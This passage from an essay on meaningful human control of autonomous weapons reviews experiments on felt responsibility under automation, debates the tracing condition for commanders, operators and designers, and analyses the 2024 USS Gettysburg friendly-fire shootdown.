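In psychology, the sense of agency is the feeling of causing things through one's own actions. People tend to answer direct questions about it in ways that flatter themselves, so many researchers measure it by asking people to estimate time intervals. A participant presses a key, hears a tone shortly afterwards and estimates the delay. People usually judge the delay to be shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when something else moved their finger, so researchers treat longer estimates as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

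Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used this measure in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, with 13 people without particular flying expertise in a flight simulator. When another aircraft appeared in their path, they had to change course. In the least automated setting, the participant chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to engage it. The other settings automated first the choice, then the entry as well, and finally the button press too. Participants then estimated the delay before a message told them whether the conflict was over.

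Each increase in automation lengthened the estimates and lowered participants' ratings of how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre. The effects were very large, with a partial eta squared of 0.69 for the estimates and 0.79 for the ratings. (Partial eta squared is the share of variation that a condition accounts for once the analysis has set aside the other effects it models. Researchers conventionally call anything above about 0.14 large.)

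In three of the four settings, participants still pressed the button themselves. They felt less like the cause when the machine had chosen the heading, even though nothing happened until they approved it. An operator in semi-automatic mode is in much the same position. But the participants had done less, and people who feel less responsible for that reason may be right. The experiment could not show whether their sense of responsibility had fallen further than their actual contribution, which would be more troubling.

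### Soldiers, orders and machine advice

Military life may affect the sense of agency even when no machine is involved. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) put Belgian participants in pairs. One could give the other a painful electric shock for money, sometimes choosing freely and sometimes following the experimenter's orders. A tone followed each key press, and participants estimated the delay between the two.

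The first study compared 38 first-year officer cadets with 39 civilian students. The civilians' estimates were 0.61 standard deviations shorter when they chose freely than when they followed orders. The cadets' estimates hardly differed between the two conditions. When they chose freely, their estimates were 0.66 standard deviations longer than the civilians', as if a free choice felt to them much like an order.

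The second study compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training, and 27 privates. Like the civilians, the senior cadets gave shorter estimates when they chose freely than when they followed orders (by 0.60 standard deviations). Their estimates in the free condition were also shorter than the privates' (by 0.61 standard deviations). Junior cadets and privates showed no reliable difference between choosing and obeying.

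Caspar and colleagues suggest that training officers to be accountable restores their sense of agency. They call this tentative because they compared different people instead of following the same people over time. The privates also had much less formal education. But the junior cadets who later left the academy had shown a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed, which is evidence against the possibility that the academy simply retained people who already had a strong one. If the training explanation is right, an enlisted soldier at a console may feel less ownership of a decision than an officer would, even when both are free to make it.

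Researchers from the same military academy have since studied decisions made with a machine's help. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) asked 31 cadets to act as drone operators. The cadets looked at a radar-like grid and decided whether to attack an enemy who was sometimes close to allied troops. They worked in blocks, first with a basic display and then with an added gauge of the risk to allies or a recommendation on whether to attack. After each block, they rated how responsible they felt for their decisions on a scale from −100 to 100.

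| Help from the machine | Average felt responsibility |
|---|---|
| Basic display | 84 |
| Gauge of the risk to allies | 72 |
| Recommendation to attack or not | 59 |

The effect was large (partial eta squared 0.36), although the difference between the gauge and the recommendation was not statistically significant. This result is harder than the flight-simulator one to explain as an accurate view of who did what, because the cadets made the final decision every time. Still, a somewhat lower rating may have been reasonable, because the recommendation did some of the weighing for them.

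The same group then added time pressure in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). They gave 36 cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide on a simulated drone attack, with or without AI advice. Average felt responsibility was 75 without the AI and 69 with it (partial eta squared 0.25). It was 73 with 15 seconds and 71 with 4 seconds (0.18). The effect sizes are respectable, but both differences are small on a 200-point scale, and participants felt almost as responsible with 4 seconds to decide as with 15.

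In *Split-Second Decisions*, another experiment with cadets and officers, the AI's advice was sometimes obviously wrong. The wrong advice made participants more likely to choose the option the AI recommended, but time pressure did not increase this effect. Participants felt less responsible when working with the AI, but seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when its advice was wrong. This is somewhat reassuring for obvious errors, but less so for an operator who sees a convincing missile track and has no idea anything is wrong until after the launch.

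The Australian Army Research Centre describes a concern that soldiers will take less care the more they can blame their technology. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence against this. Participants watched video clips and decided whether to shoot, and AI labels had no statistically significant effect on whether they decided correctly. Many stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. But the clips lasted about 20 seconds, which some participants found too slow to feel urgent, and the researchers measured decisions and confidence, not whether participants felt responsible.

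### What a judged interval says about a weapons crew

None of these experiments tested a crew operating a real weapon, and the judged intervals are especially hard to apply to such a crew. According to *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding*, a body of research suggests that judged intervals shorten because people see one event as the cause of another, not because they act intentionally. Predictability and attention may also contribute. If so, an operator's shortened estimates might show only that they saw a clear connection between the button and the launch.

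The two measures also gave different results in the 2023 drone experiment. Felt responsibility fell by 25 points, while judged intervals did not change with the level of machine help, possibly because the delays were only 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Berberian and colleagues found an effect of automation at delays of 1.5 and 2.25 seconds, but not at their shortest delay, 0.75 seconds. A missile usually takes longer than any of these delays to reach its target, so it is unclear which result would apply to a missile battery.

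The responsibility ratings are more useful because participants directly rated the attitude that is supposed to motivate people. The ratings suggest that automation weakens felt responsibility, but even the lowest average, 59, is well above the midpoint of zero. A cadet who gave that rating could presumably still have seen that others might fairly blame them for a careless attack. So these experiments support the worry about motivation much better than they support the claim that operators fail the condition as officially worded.

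### The operator who expects blame and the programmer who does not

An operator whose name is on the engagement record may know that they will be blamed, and even that they are there as a moral crumple zone, without understanding how the weapon fails.

Expecting to answer for their decisions can help operators avoid errors. In a flight-simulation study that Cummings describes, participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer of the errors that come from relying on automation. A similar expectation might have led someone in Echo Battery to check the speed of the supposed missile in time. But this expectation cannot help an operator who does not know what to check, or whose only reliable check takes longer than the time available.

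The programmers in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example are in the opposite position to this operator, because they know the machine's limits but trust the commanders to decide how to use it.

| | Operator who expects the blame | Programmer who leaves use to the army |
|---|---|---|
| Understands how the weapon fails | No | Yes |
| Expects blame | Yes | No |
| Feels responsible | Perhaps | No |
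| Is in a position to see that blame would be fair | Doubtful | Probably, if the programmer could have warned the commander |

If expecting blame is enough for moral awareness, the operator passes and the programmer fails. On the official wording, the results may well be reversed. Programmers who know that commanders overrate the software, or could easily find out, are in a position to see that others might fairly blame them for keeping quiet. They would then meet both parts of the tracing condition, and there would be no responsibility gap. The conclusion that there is a gap seems to depend on how the programmers feel. But if the programmers had good reason to believe that the commanders understood the software, it would be unfair to blame the programmers, and they would fail on the official wording too.

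Expected blame is also a poor guide to fair blame because it can depend on how people describe the machine. Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026), in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, summarise an experiment by Petersen and Almor on harm involving AI. Describing the AI as an agent that gave advice rather than a tool someone used changed how participants assigned responsibility, especially if they had little experience with such systems. Lo Bue and colleagues warn that describing AI as an agent may shift perceived responsibility away from developers and towards users and the systems. An operator could therefore have good reason to expect more blame after hearing the weapon described as an agent at a press conference, even though nothing about the engagement had changed.

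### Can blame be legitimate without knowledge?

It would be unfair to blame an operator for failing to recognise a wrong target if they were in no position to understand how the weapon fails, even if they expected to be blamed. If expecting blame were enough to make it fair, an army could make any reprimand fair by announcing in advance who would receive it.

This means that the two parts of the tracing condition are not fully independent. Keep K(x) and M(x) for the knowledge and moral-awareness parts, and let L(x) mean that others could legitimately blame x for what the weapon does. If "moral reactions" means blame, then:

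1. M(x) → L(x), because nobody can understand that blame would be legitimate unless it would be.
2. L(x) → K(x), because fair blame requires the person at least to have been in a position to understand the weapon.
3. Therefore M(x) → K(x).

On this reading, anyone who meets the moral-awareness part also meets the knowledge part. The reverse isn't true, since a technician might know every fault in the software but have no say in how anyone uses it. If the moral-awareness part required only expecting blame or feeling responsible, a person could meet either part without meeting the other.

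The second step is questionable. An operator who skipped a briefing on IFF failures can fairly be blamed despite knowing nothing about them. This case is a counterexample if K requires actual understanding, but not if being in a position to understand is enough, since the briefing was available.

A harder case is an operator who knows that they do not understand the weapon and could ask to be replaced, but stays at the console anyway. Others can fairly blame this operator even if no amount of study would have helped them understand it. But the blame is for staying at the console, and the operator would deserve it just as much if every shot that day had hit an enemy missile. A soldier whose request to be replaced would probably be refused has a much better excuse.

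"Moral reactions" could also include milder responses than blame, such as asking for an explanation or an apology. Baum and colleagues' account of answerability without fault suggests that these can be legitimate even when the person did nothing wrong. Strict liability sometimes goes further and can require compensation from someone who had only fairly simple causal control. If the condition includes such responses, an operator could meet the moral-awareness part without the knowledge part, but meeting it would show only that they owed an explanation or some form of repair.

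An inquiry considering a reprimand therefore has to establish what the operator knew or could have found out before it treats their acceptance of responsibility as relevant. The same applies to the operator of the invented battery, who scored 4 out of 5 for moral responsibility largely because they expected to take the blame. A score for whether they could see that blame would be fair should probably be much closer to the 1 they received for understanding the weapon.

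## Commanders, planners and designers as the people who satisfy tracing

Operators often fail the knowledge part of the tracing condition because they lack time or information. Commanders, planners and designers have days or years to learn how a weapon fails, and the condition is satisfied if just one of them meets both parts. Several writers think such people have always held most of the control over weapons.

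### Control through planning

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that control comes from the procedure commanders follow before they deploy a weapon. The machine does not need to distinguish lawful targets or judge proportionality, the legal rule against causing civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present the argument, commanders who follow a procedure such as NATO's will use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and any who use it elsewhere have made a conscious and culpable decision, so responsibility traces to them. On this argument, someone is in control in either case, even if no operator takes part in the attack.

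Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, reaches a similar view by looking at how air forces work. Writing for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Ekelhof (2018) observed that people debating meaningful human control usually consider only the weapon and its operator during use. They also assume that people control the weapons they use today. A later article tests this assumption with the example of a pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Umbrello (2021) summarises the example in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*.

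Before the flight, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians, a recommended mix of weapons, the aim points and a weather forecast. The mission has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The pilot flies to where the bomb can reach the compound, and relies on the onboard systems and the planners' earlier checks to identify the compound. The computer suggests when to release the bomb. The pilot agrees, and the bomb steers itself by GPS to a building the pilot never sees. Afterwards, troops on the ground may have to find out what the bomb hit.

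The pilot is the last person to act before the bomb falls, but other people made most of the important decisions, which is a good reason not to assume that whoever is nearest the weapon controls it. This example is less useful as a model for air defence, because planners had time to study the compound beforehand. Nobody can brief a crew on the position of a missile that the enemy has not yet fired. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) make this objection to a Dutch proposal that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. They call the proposal "largely unhelpful" for targets that appear during an operation, and worry that it leaves the weapon unrestrained once deployed.

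Air-defence planners can still decide a great deal, including which routes friendly aircraft will take home, when they will arrive, and what crews should do if IFF fails. An air-defence plan therefore consists mostly of instructions about what not to shoot at. It works only if the crews receive it and the aircraft follow it.

### Umbrello's two levels

Umbrello combines Ekelhof's account with the one by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. At the operational level, planners set the aims of a mission, its area and the harm they will accept. At the design level, engineers build a weapon that responds to the planners' reasons and that people can understand. A sound plan can go wrong if the weapon does not behave as the planners expect, and planners who misunderstand a well-built weapon can use it dangerously. Umbrello therefore wants planners on the design teams. He thinks that if both levels work,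 even a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself need not be a problem, because the plan confines it much as it confines a soldier.

If a weapon kills no more civilians than the planners had accepted, the deaths trace to the briefing. If it kills more, investigators should ask whether the designers made it responsive enough to what the planners wanted. Umbrello adds that a commander with a kill switch may still fail the tracing condition, because someone can stop a weapon without understanding why it acts. In that case the designers may be in control. Umbrello is right that a kill switch is not enough, but he probably asks too much of the commander, who can gain a general understanding of the weapon from test results.

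Umbrello accepts that planning may not be enough when a weapon has to adapt to a changing fight, and thinks this problem is worse for ground weapons than for aircraft. For air defence, whether anyone knew the target beforehand seems to matter more than whether the weapon is on the ground or in the air. A Patriot battery, a cruiser and a fighter sent to intercept whatever comes are all in the same position, because nobody knows their targets beforehand.

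He also suggests that, because of planning, the person in direct control has too little freedom to be morally responsible. That may be true of the pilot over the compound, but it is harder to believe of the Patriot officers who held fire in 2003.

### Meaningful human command

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives people use to say what medical treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would decide beforehand, with expert advice and no time pressure, what a weapon may do when events move too fast for anyone to follow. They would prepare through exercises, trials and simulations, some of them slowed down so that people could work through each of the weapon's decisions. After a mistake, investigators could compare what the weapon did with what the directive allowed. Devitt proposes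 only the method, and leaves the legal limits for each weapon to be worked out.

This would suit the invented battery. Its commander could watch a slowed-down engagement with degraded IFF, see how many of the "hostile" labels were wrong, and decide what the battery should do. The commander would then understand how the weapon fails, rather than only being able to understand it. However, a directive for degraded IFF has no effect until somebody notices that IFF has degraded, which may be harder than recognizing that a patient is unconscious, as doctors usually can.

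In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) would drop the word "control". They think it implies micromanaging machines, and note that the United Nations experts who discuss autonomous weapons now speak of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Their alternative is based on mission command, in which leaders state what they want to achieve and how much risk they accept, then trust subordinates to decide how to do it.

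Hepworth and colleagues quote Australian military doctrine, which holds that a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions, and leads. The first three come with the post, so a commander will find it hard to deny that others may fairly blame them. But the list does not include understanding the weapon. Mission command also depends on subordinates who grasp the purpose of an order, and Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" to whether machines can satisfy several of its principles. A machine may obey an order yet defeat its purpose, as in the example of the helicopter with the broken transponder.

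### Asaro's demand and Saxon's six matters

Peter Asaro, the philosopher behind the light bulb and button example, thinks that control has to be much closer to the attack, with a human operator taking a "near-time decision" to start each one. A 2012 passage that Devitt quotes adds that this person needs enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the result. Asaro's standard would rule out much of air defence as armed forces now practise it. But Asaro does identify something that planning cannot provide, because only someone present at the time can know that a particular track is a friendly aircraft.

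Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven side with Roorda on whether control must be close in time and space. They disagree that existing procedures are enough, because a commander can follow a procedure without understanding the weapon. They rely on Dan Saxon's list, which in full gives a general six matters to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon:

1. its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that people operate, and whether civilians may be nearby
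2. whether it can comply with the laws of war in this particular battlespace
3. whether the mission or the conditions call for closer human supervision
4. whether the general or the staff could deactivate it immediately
5. how robust its software is, and whether the enemy could tamper with it or take it over
6. how well its operators or monitors have been trained, including in the laws of war

Saxon expects this to add to the load on a general's "already taxed mental capacity". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders currently meet either part of the tracing condition. They also repeat Saxon's warning that the military advantage of speed may influence how much human judgement commanders consider necessary.

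Roorda could reply that a proper procedure includes assessing these matters, so a commander who neglects them has not followed it. This is fair, but Roorda's two possibilities do not cover a commander who mistakenly believes that the staff have checked the software and trained the crew. Such a commander has neither followed the procedure nor consciously departed from it.

### Up the chain, role by role

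The people above the console differ in what they know and in how they are likely to see their own part.

| | Knows about the weapon in general | Can know about one engagement | Likely to see the outcome as theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tactical officer** | How to fight with it, and usually its current mode | What the displays show, plus reports from other units | Yes, for orders they gave |
| **Ship or battery commander** | The condition of this unit's equipment and crew | A good deal if present, otherwise very little | Yes |
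| **Force commander** | Its place in the wider defence, but few of one unit's faults | Where friendly aircraft should be, and whatever the staff report in time | Partly, since a subordinate usually decides |
| **Author of the engagement rules** | Which mistakes the rules make more likely | Nothing | Probably only if the rule itself was bad |
| **Weapons reviewer** | Test results and intended uses | Nothing | Probably only for the legal advice |
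| **Designer** | How the software works, and its known faults | Nothing | Often leaves use to the armed forces |

The last column is the least certain, because the experiments on felt responsibility studied people who made the final decision. An officer who writes rules or an engineer who writes software may feel responsibility differently.

General understanding of a weapon system is divided among several people and does not simply increase with seniority. The designer may know that certain messages can get stuck in the software, while the ship's captain knows that half the crew are new. To judge how likely the ship is to hit a friendly aircraft, someone has to know both. A weapons reviewer, who checks before a weapon enters service that its normal use would be lawful, may have excellent test data, but it was collected when the equipment worked and may not reflect its later condition.

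The force commander is the last person in the table with particular understanding, because everyone listed below has finished their work before the target appears. Having sent the aircraft up, the force commander may know more about it than the crew does, but less about the weapon.

The person who writes the engagement rules can have a large effect on an engagement without ever hearing of it. Suppose the rule is to shoot anything that the crew cannot positively identify as friendly. This is strict but workable while IFF works. If IFF fails, the rule requires the crew to shoot down their own aircraft returning home. The person who wrote the rule could easily foresee this, but would not know that IFF had failed on a particular ship that night.

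### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against Houthi forces in Yemen. On the night of 21 December, aircraft from the Truman attacked Houthi targets, and the Houthis replied with drones and missiles earlier than the cruiser's crew expected. At about 11:25 p.m. GMT, already 22 December in the Red Sea, the crew mistook an F/A-18F returning to the carrier for an anti-ship cruise missile and fired at it.

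The two aviators saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. About a minute later, the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18F and missed by roughly 100 feet. It also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025, with the names and any punishments blacked out. Many of the failures it described had occurred before that night. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), a shortage of refuelling ships had cut joint training at sea from a planned ten days to two. The cruiser had operated with the rest of the strike group (the carrier and its escorts) on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It took no part in planning the attack on Yemen, and members of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they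 would return.

The equipment had been failing for weeks. Air Force Times reports regular outages of Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. It was down for about three hours that evening, until just after 9 p.m. The cruiser's IFF had several intermittent faults, and one was that it failed to display replies in Mode 5, the encrypted military mode. The crew did not properly report these problems up the chain of command, and the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Aviationist lists the IFF malfunction among the causes, which fits the other accounts much better than its statement that no mechanical failure contributed.

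As the jets were returning, the watch in the cruiser's combat information centre was changing over. A helicopter was also landing on the ship, so the crew had to reduce their radar coverage. The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was faulty. People aboard the Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown".

Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the cruiser, decided to fire. The investigators judged the decision wrong given all the information available to him, and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent". (TWZ prints "responsible", but two other outlets print "reasonable".) They also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation, that his team could not help him regain his understanding of it, and that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him.

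The officers above him were slow to react. At 11:25, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to the investigation, the battle watch captain, the officer standing watch for the strike group's admiral, gave no order to cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes. The two launches came within about a minute of each other, so most of that delay made no difference to either jet, but a very quick order might have prevented the second shot. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that the investigators thought the admiral should have stopped it.

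At least three of Saxon's six matters were unsatisfactory that night. The software was unreliable, the crew had trained too little with the ships and aircraft around them, and nobody stopped the firing quickly. Conditions also called for closer supervision than anyone provided. The Navy had procedures for all this. For instance, the air and missile defence commander was supposed to approve the air wing's defence plan but had not fully done so, and not every unit involved received the plan.

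Roorda's argument holds only if commanders follow the procedure properly, so the shootdown does not refute it, but it shows how easily people can depart from a procedure without deciding to. If the watch did not know that IFF had failed, nobody on watch can have consciously chosen to fight without it.

The case also counts against relying on "command" to solve the problem. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the strike group used command by negation, in which subordinate commanders act on their own judgement unless the admiral or the battle watch captain overrules them. Hepworth and colleagues recommend something close to this, but with machines as the subordinates. Command by negation gives a superior real control only if the superior knows enough to object.

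### Two accounts of the same failure

Eyer's account emphasises the designers' role much more. He wrote it around February 2025, ten months before the Navy published its findings, and relied on unnamed sources. Aegis includes a program that handles IFF replies, and Eyer reports that the Navy's engineering command rushed it to the Gettysburg with faults that the command did not disclose. Three kinds of message could get stuck in the program: Mode 5 replies, the position reports that aircraft send over Link 16, and reports from the ship's electronic-warfare operators. One of those operators had apparently recognised the jet from its radar emissions, but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck. Eyer says the engineers had known about the electronic-warfare fault since 2021.

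Eyer also describes chances that people missed that night. One operator on the cruiser had received a friendly IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar. Someone on the carrier announced over the air-defence circuit that the aircraft was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

Eyer concludes that the combination of faults made the engagement inevitable. The Navy's investigators found instead that people on watch across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". Their finding is easier to believe, partly because Eyer's account includes several people who could have prevented it by speaking up. But the Navy was investigating itself, and it has since confirmed part of what Eyer wrote. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and another said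 that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the shootdown.

The first officer said that the Navy had "discovered" how widespread the IFF problem was. This suggests that its leaders did not know beforehand, though individual engineers may have known.

### Who met both parts before the launch?

Hodges is the strongest candidate for satisfying tracing. He had commanded the ship since February 2023, and the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) describes him as the strike group's air and missile defence commander as well. If so, the approval the defence plan still lacked was his. He also knew the plan had changed during the night. When the strike group reassigned some of the attacking jets to air defence, he was surprised and called his superiors to voice concern.

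Hodges fairly clearly met the moral-awareness part. Eyer writes that the captain bears ultimate responsibility and that "this has always been the code." Captains might expect blame under such a code whether or not they deserve it. But Hodges could also see that blame for a careless decision would be fair, because he had the authority to investigate his ship's faults, demand more information and hold fire.

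The knowledge part is harder, because Hodges did not know that the tracks were friendly and probably did not understand how unreliable the ship's identification had become. But when the investigators discussed the equipment and the crew's lack of proficiency, they described him as "possessing the ability to have understood and mitigated both". This is very close to saying he was in a position to understand them.

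They seem to be right about the equipment. Several sailors told them that IFF often failed, so a captain could have found this out by asking, even if nobody had told him about the faulty software. Their judgement is less convincing for the engagement itself. Some of the information "available" to Hodges was known to people who did not tell him, or was possibly in a message stuck in a computer. A captain can fairly be expected to question a crew about recurring faults over several weeks, but it is much harder to question everyone in the room about one track during an attack.

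So Hodges probably met both parts if general understanding is enough and he only had to be in a position to have it, but he did not meet them if the condition requires someone who actually understood. The case is also weaker support than it first appears for the view that people above the console satisfy tracing, because Hodges himself made the decision to fire and was therefore acting as the engagement operator as well as the commander. He is a better candidate than most operators because he had also had weeks to prepare.

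The other candidates are less convincing:

- **The admiral** had the authority to stop the second shot and a staff that was beginning to see the mistake. There is little evidence that he understood the cruiser's faults before the first.
- **The battle watch captain** was in a position to understand what was happening once the reports came in, but by then the Gettysburg was already firing.
- **The person on the carrier** who recognised the jet had the right particular understanding, if Eyer's sources are correct. But nothing suggests that this person knew how the cruiser's weapons were failing or had any authority over them.
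- **The engineers** may have had the best actual understanding of the software. If they knew that it could lose friendly identifications and chose not to warn the ship, they could also see that others might fairly blame them, whether or not they felt responsible. One of them could then have met both parts, but Eyer's unnamed sources are the main evidence for this.

### Taking responsibility afterwards

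Officials told Military.com that Hodges was leaving command on schedule and under regular circumstances, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over* (2025). By then he had been in command for almost two years. Some reports give the impression that the Navy fired him. Air Force Times and TWZ both write that he was "relieved" in January 2025, and TWZ puts this straight after the findings against him. But naval officers also use the word for an ordinary handover, and the Navy's notice uses it to say that Captain John Lucas took over at a ceremony on 30 January.

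U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) provides similar evidence. It states that the Navy relieved the captain of the Truman, which had collided with a merchant ship in February, because it had lost confidence in his ability to command. It does not say that the Navy relieved Hodges. Eyer also wrote that Hodges had not been fired, though Eyer expected Hodges's career to be over.

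The Navy may still have punished him. It announced "accountability actions" without saying what they were or who faced them. Some of the aviators had already complained that nobody seemed to be held accountable.

One senior officer, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, publicly accepted blame. In endorsing the investigation, he wrote that as fleet commander "I failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group, given the state of its equipment and its proficiency. He thought an accurate assessment would have led people to question more and support the cruiser better.

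Wikoff's statement is unusually direct for someone so senior, but it does not establish that the shootdown traces to him, because it is evidence that he did not actually understand the risk when it mattered. He may have been in a position to understand it, since a fleet commander can demand reports on equipment and training. But the cruiser's crew had not properly reported the ship's faults to their superiors, so he might not have learned of the risk from them.

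His statement is also only weak evidence of how he saw his responsibility before the launch. In the comparable case of the Truman's collision, investigators found that the captain had "abdicated his responsibility" for navigation to his subordinates, but the admiral who reviewed their report praised the captain's interview with them as "a master class in ownership and accountability".

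## When knowledge and responsibility lie with different people

Wikoff accepted blame for a risk he had not understood. If Eyer's sources are right, some engineers understood part of that risk and did not warn the ship. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap when knowledge and responsibility are divided this way, as in their example of the programmers and the commanders, because no individual meets both parts of the tracing condition.

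Nobody in the example means any harm. The commanders' excuse is that they did not know the software's limits, and the programmers' excuse is that they thought the decision to use the weapon belonged to someone else. The programmers' excuse fails if they could see that commanders overrated the software, so an example in which everyone is excused needs programmers with good reason to think that the commanders knew its limits.

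Suppose the invented battery's programmers write a clear warning that the software mislabels ten times as many friendly aircraft when IFF degrades. An editor who does not see why this matters cuts the warning from the commanders' manual. The battery's commander reads the manual carefully and accepts full responsibility for the battery. After hearing that IFF is failing, the commander still leaves the battery in automatic mode, and that night it destroys a friendly helicopter.

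### Must one person have both?

The case for requiring one person to meet both parts rests on prevention:

1. A weapon is under meaningful human control only if somebody would step in when it is likely to do something wrong.
2. People step in only if they recognise the danger and think it is their job to prevent it.
3. So at least one person must do both.

Good communication is a way of meeting the requirement. If one person recognises the danger and warns another, whose job it is to act, the second person then recognises it too. This answers the objection that two people could divide knowledge and responsibility between them, but only if "understanding" the weapon means knowing enough to make the decision at hand. The commander did not need to read the code, because the one sentence that the editor cut would have been a good enough reason to leave automatic mode.

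The case against the requirement is that no one person in a large organisation can understand a modern weapon, so everyone involved relies on other people's expertise, and this is often reasonable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a pilot may trust an inspector's signature, so it seems unfair to demand more of a commander who trusts a manual.

The best reply is that reasonable trust can excuse someone without giving them control. The pilot needs to know whether the aircraft is fit to fly today, and the inspector's signature certifies that it is. The commander needed to know how the software behaves when IFF fails, but the shortened manual covered only how it behaves when IFF works. Trusting the manual may well make the commander blameless for what happened to the helicopter, but it did not make anyone more likely to save it.

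The requirement can still be too strict when a danger arises from two facts that different people know. An engineer might know that certain messages get stuck in a ship's software, while the captain knows that half the crew are new. Suppose a standing rule takes the weapon out of automatic mode whenever anyone reports either problem. The rule could prevent a disaster even if nobody learns of both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that whoever wrote the rule satisfies the condition, since the condition covers everyone in the weapon's design history. But that person knows nothing about this ship and may have retired years ago. It seems more natural to say that the engineer, the captain and the rule control the weapon together.

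### Letting linked people satisfy the condition together

A relaxed requirement would let knowledge and responsibility lie with different people if there is a reliable link between them. Without that link, the requirement would be far too weak, because the battery with the shortened manual would satisfy it. For the link to be reliable, the person who knows about a fault must have a duty to report it and know whom to tell. The person in charge must have the authority to act and must receive the warning in time and in a usable form.

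Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, similarly note that if people's roles in any organisation fit together badly, information that one member passes on may never reach the others who need it. They regard aligning roles better as a way to increase meaningful human control within the organisation. Robbins (2023), in *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, likewise suggests asking whether each person and body involved, including designers, operators and governments, has the control they need.

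Links can be much weaker than they look on an organisation chart. Suppose a programmer's warning has to pass through a project office, a headquarters and a battalion to reach the battery. If each of the four handovers succeeds 90% of the time, the warning arrives only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). For it to arrive 95% of the time, each handover would have to succeed almost 99% of the time. Adding a second, independent route of the same length and reliability would raise the chance of arrival to about 88%. The Patriot units in Kuwait had no working route for one important warning, since nobody told them about the false missile tracks that a battery in Jordan had already seen.

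Several people can each be fully to blame for their own failures, because blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided among them. For example, a programmer might hide a fault and a commander might ignore a separate warning about it. Kiener even argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. A common worry is that sharing responsibility gives everyone a smaller portion and makes them feel it less. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that the moral burden of using force must stay undiluted with the people who decide when and how to use it. This is sensible as a warning about psychology, because people do take less care when they expect someone else to act.

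The relaxed requirement therefore seems defensible, but it is harder to satisfy than it sounds. Someone has to check that the links work, and a link that takes days is too slow for an operator who has 20 seconds.

### Holding the armed force responsible

One could also argue that the armed force itself knows the limits and bears the responsibility, even if none of its members does both. Philosophers such as Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that organisations can be agents in their own right, because their procedures can produce decisions that no member supports.

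Suppose three staff officers must decide whether a battery should use automatic mode. They agree that it should only if IFF is reliable, the crew is ready and the list of friendly flight routes is up to date. They settle each of these three questions by majority vote.

| | Is IFF reliable? | Is the crew ready? | Are the routes up to date? | Would choose automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
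| Officer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Officer C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes, under the procedure** |

All three officers would have kept the battery out of automatic mode, but their procedure puts it in that mode. If the battery then destroys a friendly aircraft, each officer can truthfully say that the decision was not theirs.

The philosopher David Copp uses similar cases to argue that organisations are moral agents. As Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reconstruct his argument, if an organisation could not be blamed, nobody would be to blame in cases where every member involved has a good excuse or justification. Copp finds this too implausible to accept, so he concludes that the organisation can be blamed.

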